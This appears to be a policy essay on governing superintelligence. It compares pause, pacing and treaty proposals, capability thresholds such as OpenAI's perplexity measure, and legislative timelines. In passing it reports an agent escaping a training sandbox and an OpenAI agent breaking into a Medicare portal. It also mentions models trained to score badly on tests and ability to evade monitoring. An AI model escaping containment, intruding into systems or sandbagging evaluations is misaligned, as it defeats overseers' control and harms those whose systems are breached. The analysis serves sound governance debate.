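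Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible mechanism but don't show that it is already under way or how fast it would move. Ball's point about unemployment suggests it has been slow so far. Still, the distinction between tasks and governance gives little protection against it, because each step may be an ordinary decision to automate a task.

The benefits office could reach that point without anyone choosing it. It buys an agent to handle claims, and experienced officials leave. The tribunal adopts another agent to summarise appeals, and legislators use a third to draft benefits law. Each purchase saves money, and each contract lets the buyer cancel. After fifteen years, parliament votes to end the arrangement and learns that nobody in the country can still run the system by hand. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have. A useful measure for the office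 would be how many weeks it could keep paying rent support with every agent switched off.

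## When would the conditions be met, and who would judge?

Parliament could make that measure a precondition by barring the office from buying another agent until it can pay rent support for eight weeks without using any. An inspector could test this in one summer. The conditions people want to place on superintelligence are much harder to test, and people who agree on them still disagree about when anyone could meet them.

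### As AI spreads, step by step, beforehand or never

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think existing institutions can cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the work around them. Regulation and the danger of mistakes slow adoption further in risky fields such as medicine. On their view, courts, regulators and professional bodies therefore have time to adapt, and each can judge its own field, as the tribunal does for the benefits agent. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, since an AI can do little harm unless people give it access to money, weapons or infrastructure. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build AI, because restrictions concentrate power in the few companies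 still allowed to build it.

This is persuasive for benefits offices and hospitals, but some harms can happen before adoption. No Australian agency had adopted the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't protect against AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants companies to meet the conditions step by step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He wants a US law with five elements: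 risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and a managed pace for the whole frontier. OpenAI's two principles of 30 November also let companies continue past each threshold once they have shown their safeguards.

The best argument for going step by step is that researchers learn most from models that exist. They can test a monitoring method on this year's model but not on a superintelligence. But the risks add up. If each of twenty steps carried a 2% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

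Others want the conditions met before anyone builds superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Developers would then have no chance to learn from their mistakes. The researchers say that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable by the standards people apply to nuclear power. They accept that a halt could last decades and would mean giving up some of AI's benefits.

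The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks such a halt should never end. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that to control an AI, people must understand its reasons, predict its actions and verify its design. He thinks they can't do this for something far more intelligent than they are. For example, anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player would play just as well. Verification also has no end, because someone has to verify the verifier, and a system that keeps learning must stay safe after every change.

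To illustrate the problem, Yampolskiy describes a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. A car under her literal control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway, which is dangerous. One that interprets the order sensibly waits for a safe place, and one that guesses at her wishes drives to the next toilet. The last car takes control from her, driving her to the gym without being asked because exercise would do her good.

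However, people can know a system's limits without predicting its actions. The owner of a chess program can't foresee its moves but knows that it can't empty her bank account. Yampolskiy's arguments show that control of a superintelligence would be imperfect, but people already accept imperfect control of aircraft and power stations. He can reply that humanity survives when control of those systems fails. OpenAI now accepts part of his case. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the company's warning that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI concludes that the gap between AI and people needs a limit.

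### The tests on offer

The best-known test comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has nearly the same clause and also calls for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control.

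On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, issued the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and call safety and security "absolute prerequisites". They say lower-risk uses may move faster, while those that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it.

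Their emphasis on reversibility is sensible because it calls for the most caution where a mistake would last longest. But "human oversight" is a weak condition if it doesn't specify which human. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whether the statement would protect the agency of the operator, the overseer or the person whose case the system decides.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities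 grow. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the magazine Reason, argues that the bill would cover existing systems. A ban on superintelligence alone would reduce that risk but might take effect too late.

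Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to put the 2025 Statement into practice. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². The prohibition is strict enough to cover DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone could own up to 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would need about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴.

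| Test | Condition | Evidence | Judge | Barred until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | It *will* be done safely and controllably | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | Developing superintelligence |
| Pro-Human Declaration | It *can* be done safely and controllably | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | Developing superintelligence |
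| OpenAI's two principles | Safeguards are sufficient for the next threshold | A demonstration, not yet defined | Nobody named | Passing that threshold |
| EU advisers' statement | Safeguards match the risk | Stronger testing and human oversight | Evaluators independent of the companies | High-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses |
| MONITOR Act | The government approves the model | Evaluations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Releasing an advanced model |
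| SAFE AI Act | The model isn't dangerous and keeps to any limit on growth | Evaluations, some by officials inside companies | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Whatever the regulator blocks |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress changes the law | A new vote | Congress | Superintelligence and its listed precursors |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence no longer carries catastrophic risks | Solutions to the critical alignment problems | A council that starts with the US and China | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and dangerous research |

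The MONITOR Act is clear about who would judge, but it covers only the release of models, so a company could still use an unapproved model internally to build the next one.

### What counts as consensus?

The Declaration says "can" where the Statement says "will", and that difference could decide whether the prohibition ends. Suppose every expert agrees that a careful team could build a safe superintelligence in fifteen years, but that the companies now racing would build an unsafe one in three years. The Declaration's scientific condition would be met because it requires only that superintelligence *can* be built safely, while the Statement's would not because it requires that superintelligence *will* be built safely.

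Even the signatories read these texts differently. One, writing in Asia Times, described the Statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Mustafa Suleyman set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025 and signed the Declaration four months later.

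The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories to the Statement, including five Nobel laureates. That many signatures can show that there isn't yet a consensus on safety. A survey could show when one has arrived, but a petition can't, because it doesn't count people who decline to sign. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

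A headcount can also hide a serious risk. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other 10 put it at 50%. Nine in ten agree that the danger is small, but the average estimate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

Whoever runs the survey must therefore decide in advance how low the estimates have to be, how much weight to give a worried minority, and whether to include employees of AI companies. Many of the people who know the systems best work at these companies, but some employees own shares whose value depends on the result.

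### Who speaks for the public across borders?

"Strong public buy-in" has the same gap, and the public in question lives in nearly 200 countries. The Future of Life Institute measured it with a poll of Americans, only 5% of whom supported the current state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone can dislike the lack of rules and still want superintelligence soon, so a campaign group shouldn't certify buy-in, and a company that wants to build superintelligence shouldn't either.

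In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI proposed that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it didn't know how to design a process for this. Constantin reports that OpenAI's latest proposal again leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without explaining how society would make that decision.

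Scher and colleagues' treaty would at least create a council whose members could enforce a decision. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, arguing that both are so powerful that an agreement without either would fail. But the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people, and China's government doesn't answer to voters. Other states could join the council later. This arrangement may be tolerable for a decision to prevent superintelligence, since that decision leaves everyone roughly where they are and a later generation can reverse it. A decision to go ahead would need much broader agreement. At a minimum, the treaty could require the approval of states with most of the world's population before the council lifts the prohibition.

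### OpenAI's measure

OpenAI's thresholds depend on a way to measure how capable a model is. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "perplexity" in November. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

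Perplexity is e to the power L, where L is the average loss per token, and a lower figure means better prediction. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. These multiply to 0.1, so the loss is −ln(0.1)/3, or 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's plan. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity (the loss, L) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse. Under his plan, developers would therefore agree not to cross a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

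This measure is attractive because a company can calculate it before anyone knows what a new model can do. It is also better than a limit on computing power alone, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations in 2030 would be far stronger than one trained with 10²⁴ today, and perplexity would reflect much of that gain.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, they score about 0.77 and 0.63, so a limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. The companies would also have to use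 the same test passage and keep it out of their training data.

The larger problem is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards models that have already learned to predict text for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

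According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a limit on perplexity would have missed most of the progress between them.

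Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Companies normally want a low loss, but this limit would give them a reason to want a high one. The third objection is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

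Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear. Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements", so the two scientists may not disagree much. But a company could train a model to do badly on Kaplan's tests as well, and outsiders would need access to the company's training records to find out.

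### Can a company judge its own threshold?

Companies sometimes stop voluntarily. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Both decisions depend on the company's own judgement, and outsiders can't easily tell when a company has quietly changed its mind.

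Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit Anthropic, even if it sincerely wanted safety. OpenAI's measure would similarly favor OpenAI, since a limit on loss per token would probably restrict Anthropic's models before its own. Kaplan's objections still hold, regardless of what his company stands to gain from them.

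A company can also influence its judge by helping to write the law. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He says it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The principles in Amodei's November essay go further than the draft Hashim describes, so the bill Anthropic supports next will be better evidence of its position than either text.

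It would be better for the company to produce the evidence and someone else to decide. A regulator could keep a test passage secret, score every company's models on it per character, and have its own staff test the models after training. Unlike METR, the regulator in all three Commerce Department bills could also block a dangerous model.

### The forecasts

How urgent this is depends on how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all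 tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Forecasts that change this much in one update could change back. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, and outsiders can't check that estimate. Apollo Research, a safety lab, has called on companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Regular reports would help people check whether the forecasters are right, and would burden companies far less than a pause.

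The speed-up also means that more progress happens during a legal delay. If AI doubles the pace of a company's research, an 18-month delay allows three years' worth of progress at the old pace. A law that takes effect on a fixed date may come after the systems it was meant for, so thresholds based on what a model can do have an advantage, provided someone has the power to enforce them when a model reaches them.

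### How long each legal route would take

Congress is unlikely to move quickly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if the president signed it today, they would not begin until June 2028.

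The estimates below assume that the next Congress acts unusually fast and the president signs each bill on 30 June 2027. They also assume that a ban would apply at once and that the MONITOR Act's regulator would need a year to hire staff and begin work. Estimates for a treaty are based on the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, which took effect nearly five years after talks began. Estimates for a new European law are based on the AI Act, whose high-risk rules will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

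| Route | When it would take effect |
|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Already in effect, since 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord's minimum standards | 31 January 2027, but voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 30 June 2027 |
| MONITOR Act | Mid-2028 |
| SAFE AI Act, most measures | End of 2028 |
| US–China treaty, with talks from January 2027 | End of 2031 |
| New EU law, proposed in January 2027 | Summer 2033 |

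If the AI Futures Project is right, only the first three would be in place before AI can replace the best AI researchers, and the ban would be in place by then only if AI reaches that point in the second half of 2027. By the group's figures, there is at least a 35% chance that the SAFE AI Act's main measures would start after AI had overtaken top experts at nearly everything. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how AI spreads, the law would take effect in plenty of time.

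The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But its powers apply to models on the EU market, so they may not reach an American company that keeps its most capable model for internal research. The US government can also act without a new law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to approving models. Without a law, a later president could easily drop that approach.

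A deliberate slowdown could give the slower routes time to work. If AI could otherwise replace the best researchers in mid-2027, companies would have to delay it by about 18 months for the SAFE AI Act to be ready, and by four and a half years for the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. On those figures, even the 18-month delay would need China's cooperation well before a treaty could be ready. Amodei notes that the two governments have taken a first step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
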